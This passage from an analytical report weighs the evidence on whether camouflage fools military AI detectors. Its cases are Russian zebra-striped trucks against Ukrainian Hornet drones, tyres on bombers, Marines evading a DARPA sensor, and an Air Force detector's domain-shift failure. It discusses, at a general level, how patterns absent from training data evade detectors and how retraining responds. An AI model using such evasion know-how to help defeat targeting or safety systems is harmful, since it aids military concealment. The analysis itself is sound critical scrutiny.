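Without results from SABER, the closest evidence to a field test comes from the war in Ukraine and two US military tests. These cases involved real equipment and conditions, but none was designed to measure an adversarial attack, and nobody has shown that any of them involved a pattern computed to fool a model.

### The striped trucks

At the end of May 2026, photographs of Russian army trucks with bold white stripes began to spread on Telegram and X. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in at least two patterns, one of roughly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling leaf shapes. The paint covered almost the whole truck, including the wheels and tyres. It isn't clear whether the crews painted white over black or directly over the standard dark green. According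 to SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era 'Dazzle' Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* (2026), the location of one widely shared KAMAZ photograph is unknown.

Commentators quickly compared the paint to "dazzle" camouflage, which the artist Norman Wilkinson devised for British warships in 1917. It made a ship's speed and heading harder to judge through a periscope, but didn't hide the ship. The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, as summarised in Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, pointed out that recognition software doesn't rely on speed or heading. The naval record is therefore a poor guide to whether the trucks' paint works.

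The claim about its purpose comes mainly from pro-Russian bloggers and sites such as www1.ru, whose article *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) names the Hornet, a US-made attack drone. RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, reports that Ukraine has used the Hornet since spring 2026 and that each one costs about $6,000. Ukraine was using the Hornet and other drones to hit supply trucks up to 200 kilometres behind the front, on roads that civilians also use.

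### Where paint could interfere

RFE/RL describes the Hornet's attack as "choose-and-forget". An operator selects an object, which the software may already have flagged, and the drone flies the attack by itself. Some experts have suggested the drone can also choose targets without a person. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, denied this and said a human authorises every strike.

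If the paint works at all, it probably works before the operator chooses a target. One person supervising several drones can't watch every video feed closely, so a truck that the software fails to flag may go unnoticed. After the operator has chosen, high-contrast stripes might make the truck easier to track. Newdick also assumes that the paint is meant for the search phase. But a Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, says the Hornet uses AI in the final phase of flight, where there is the least reason to expect the stripes to help.

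The argument for painting stripes on trucks is that it makes them look unlike the images a detector was trained on. Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a detector learns to associate colours, patterns and textures with labels, so stripes missing from its training images would certainly affect it. Developers also deliberately keep military target classes narrow. De Cubber gave the example of a detector for military buses, which nobody would want to pick out school buses as well. A narrow class is also more likely to exclude a repainted truck.

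A pattern doesn't have to be optimised to hide a vehicle from a detector. In the tests by Phute and colleagues, random colours were sometimes enough to hide the simulated car. There is no public evidence that anyone optimised the Russian stripes against a detector. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams*, by contrast, optimises its patterns and tests them against four generations of YOLO and many backgrounds. A Russian unit could have chosen its stripes by testing them on a captured drone, but nobody could tell that from a photograph.

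Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026) collects comments from several Russian bloggers who doubt that the striped paint works. The channel Military Informant thought the stripes were unlikely to affect current algorithms, and the blogger Kirill Fedorov called them useless against a drone flown by hand. Another channel, Two Majors, reported that Perplexity, Gemini and Grok all recognised a striped truck and detected the camouflage.

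These doubts are a little more credible because they come from people who want Russia to win, but the chatbot test is weak evidence. A chatbot runs on far larger computers than a $6,000 drone can carry, and the circulating photographs show the trucks from the ground at close range. In an image taken from the air at a distance, a truck may cover only a few dozen pixels.

### Retraining

Ukraine can respond by adding pictures of striped trucks to its detector's training data. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that this would take thousands of images, and that Russia could then change the paint and Ukraine would have to start again. If Russian crews introduced a new pattern every 30 days, and Ukraine needed 10 days to collect pictures, retrain the detector and update its drones, each pattern would help for at most a third of the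 time.

The thousands of images don't all have to be photographs. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) covers AI image editing for detectors that must recognise military vehicles under unfamiliar camouflage. Its real training set has only 24 photographs of each of 15 vehicle types, all without camouflage. An editing program could, in principle, add many kinds of stripes to images of the same few trucks before a striped truck appears on a road. The ARMOR defence similarly trained a detector on cars covered with patches of random pixels.

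The same study tests detectors on real photographs from the web of vehicles under netting or branches. The pictures are mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicles usually remain clearly visible, and telling similar types apart is harder than detecting them. If the same is true of striped trucks, a drone might report a KAMAZ as another type of truck. That still counts as a detection if the drone is looking for any truck, but the error matters if the software has to distinguish military trucks from civilian ones.

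Training a detector on each new pattern could also teach it to rely less on paint and more on the shape of the cab, wheels and cargo bed. If so, Newdick seems too pessimistic in raising the possibility of endless new patterns that keep programmers busy for little gain. False alarms are a more serious problem, because they could get civilian drivers killed on shared supply roads. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle.

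### Human eyes and thermal cameras

People can spot the stripes far more easily than dark green paint. Newdick argues that they make sense only where Ukrainians are unlikely to be watching, whether directly or through a drone's camera. On a road shared with civilians, a drone operator could also infer that a striped lorry is probably military, since a civilian haulier is unlikely to paint one this way. Developers could train a drone to look for the stripes, and Newdick notes that it could treat anything marked with them as hostile.

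Cross-checking with a thermal camera could also expose the truck. Marijan expects the stripes to offer very little protection if the drone relies mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, says their effect depends on how the drone combines data from its cameras and on whether the paint reduces the heat signature. White paint stays cooler in the sun than dark green, so the stripes might show up faintly in a thermal image on a bright day, but the engine would still be hot.

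### What Ukraine says, and the missing results

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, made the most confident Ukrainian statement. According to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), he said on 3 June that the paint would not prevent his troops "in any way" from burning the trucks. He gave no figures. He could be right even if the paint fools detection software as intended, because a pilot who sees a striped truck can still hit it.

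Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but he declined to discuss specifics. A Ukrainian weapons maker named Matviyuk, quoted in Air Force Times, said that autonomous targeting is effective in large offensives "where targets are not camouflaged". The remark suggests that at least one manufacturer still regards camouflage as a real limit, although it wasn't about the striped trucks.

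In July, Humphreys' research group returned to the subject in the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), which explains why striped trucks might confuse a model and notes that people still fly battlefield drones remotely. It does not report any measurements of the stripes' effect. As of early December 2026, no public source appears to give detection or strike rates for the striped trucks.

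### Tyres on bombers

In 2023, satellite pictures of Russia's Engels airbase showed two Tu-95 bombers with car tyres laid on top of them. CNN's Cotovio and Mezzofiore could not verify the reason when they reported this in *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires*. Experts suggested that the tyres might shield the aircraft from drones, make them less visible, or both.

The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* (2023) proposed that the tyres were meant to confuse cruise missiles that use image matching. Such a missile compares its camera's view with a stored picture of the target, so covering the wings with tyres makes the match worse if the stored picture shows them bare. A neural network that has learned the general appearance of aircraft works differently, and tyres that defeat one system might not affect the other.

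In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a discussion of AI and data. With tyres on the wings, Moore said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". The War Zone treated this as confirmation of its theory and put "U.S. Military Confirms" in its headline. Business Insider reported it more carefully, as a statement that the tactic can confuse such systems. Moore's remark is good evidence that tyres affect some models, but it doesn't establish why Russia put them there or that any missile missed because of them. Russia has given no details, according to Xataka On.

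There is better evidence that the tyres were really on the aircraft than that the paint was really on the trucks. When a Telegram channel posted a picture of a tyre-covered Su-34, The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* matched it to a satellite image of the same parking spot at an airbase near Voronezh. Other Su-34s in the satellite image looked lighter and more even in tone, apparently because they had no tyres. Records of which aircraft Ukraine aimed at and which it hit could therefore be used to compare aircraft with and without tyres, but neither side has published them.

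RFE/RL also reports that Russia has painted decoy outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases.

### Marines in a cardboard box

The best-known exercise tested a system from DARPA's Squad X programme that was supposed to detect people approaching a squad. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, in which DARPA's Phil Root describes the test. A squad of Marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, any Marine who could touch the robot without being detected would win.

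The system detected none of the eight Marines who tried to approach it unnoticed. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Another two hid under a cardboard box, and Root recalled that "you could hear them giggling the whole time". One held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The article does not include how the other three approached.

The Marines set out to deceive the system without running an optimisation against it. They had watched it collect pictures of people walking, which gave them a good idea of what to avoid. The somersaults are the most informative tactic because the whole body stayed in view and only the movement and posture were unusual. A box or a tree can also hide a person from a human guard, although a guard would probably be suspicious of a box moving across a field.

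Eight successes in eight independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69%, and these attempts weren't independent, since some Marines worked in pairs and all of them faced the same system on one day. The story is also second-hand, and the article gives no date for the test. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result didn't represent what AI could do in 2023. Drones in 2026 use newer detectors, but the exercise is still a useful example of how people can find a gap in training data without knowing about gradients.

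### The Air Force's missile detector

A detector can fail just as badly without an attack. In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program meant to find surface-to-surface missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the developers first gave the program data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When they switched to a different sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25% of the time.

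The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its own answers, although people sometimes misreport it as the accuracy from which the program fell to 25%. For 100 identifications, its scores would have implied that about 90 were correct, when only 25 were. A confidence threshold can't fix this, because most of the wrong answers would also pass it. For the same reason, an operator can't rely on a low score to reveal that a truck is unlike those in the training data.

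The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so Simpson's account doesn't show which change caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data. According to the article, militaries often have plenty of images from one viewpoint and very few from others, and developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images.

This makes it hard to tell why a drone missed a truck. If a Hornet flies past a striped KAMAZ, the paint may have hidden the truck, but the truck may also have been dusty or partly behind trees, or the drone may have approached from an angle its training images didn't cover. An unpainted KAMAZ on the same road, seen by the same drone in the same light, would help separate these explanations.

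| Case | Computed against a model? | Comparison | What success would mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Striped trucks | no evidence of it | none published | drones flag striped trucks less often than plain ones on the same roads |
| Tyres on aircraft | no evidence of it | none published | a missile fails to recognise the aircraft, as opposed to hitting the tyres and doing less damage |
| Marines | no | no detection rate given for Marines walking normally that day | a Marine touches the robot undetected |
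| Air Force detector | no, and nobody was attacking it | no accuracy given for the original sensor and angle | there was no attacker; the developers needed accuracy to hold up with the new sensor |

### What gets photographed

Strike videos can make the paint look less effective than it is. Suppose drones pass 100 striped trucks, the software overlooks 60 of them, and operators hit 20 of the rest. Ukraine can then publish 20 videos of burning striped trucks. It has no strikes to show for the 60 overlooked trucks, and the drone crews may never know they passed them. Viewers would reasonably conclude that the paint had failed, even though it had hidden most of the trucks.

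Oryx's (2022) widely used count of equipment losses in the war includes only vehicles with photographic or video evidence, and Oryx warns that the true number is significantly higher. A burnt-out truck may also have no visible paint left, so even a careful analyst could count it as plain. Pictures taken before a strike have the opposite bias, because people are more likely to photograph a zebra-striped truck than a green one. The number of pictures online is therefore a poor measure of how many trucks have the paint.

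Large strike totals aren't enough to judge the striped paint without the number of trucks that drones encountered. Euromaidan Press describes an attack on a Russian column near Malynivka in which Ukrainian drones hit more than 50 vehicles. Charter 97 cites a count by Oko Gora, a project that analyses public images, of more than 60 trucks burned on two southern highways in three weeks of May. Most of those losses came before the striped trucks attracted attention, so they can't show whether the paint worked.

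Even good records might not quickly show whether striped paint protects trucks. Suppose 60 trucks burn on a road where 10% of the traffic is striped. If the paint has no effect, about 6 of the burnt trucks should be striped, and if it halves the risk, about 3. But even if the paint has no effect, there is about a 14% chance that 3 or fewer would be striped. Commanders might also paint the trucks that take the most dangerous routes, which would make effective paint look useless or even harmful.

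The amount of news coverage is no better as a measure, because some articles only restate others. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* restates RFE/RL's reporting, and Militarnyi's *Russian Forces Use WWI-Era Dazzle Camouflage to Counter AI Drones* restates Newdick's. Later versions also tend to state the claims more firmly. RFE/RL wrote that the stripes "may be able to" throw off some optical systems. The summary on the website of Humphreys' laboratory, *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), says that experts "confirm" that they can. The Russian site InoSMI ran a translated American article under a headline claiming that Ukrainian drones had begun to see worse.

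Both armies also have good reasons to keep real results secret. Ukraine would show Russia which pattern to copy if it published its detector's miss rate, and Russia would help Ukraine retrain the detector if it published evidence that a pattern worked. Public boasts reveal much less, and either side may make them to reassure its own drivers and pilots or to persuade the enemy to waste time on paint or software.
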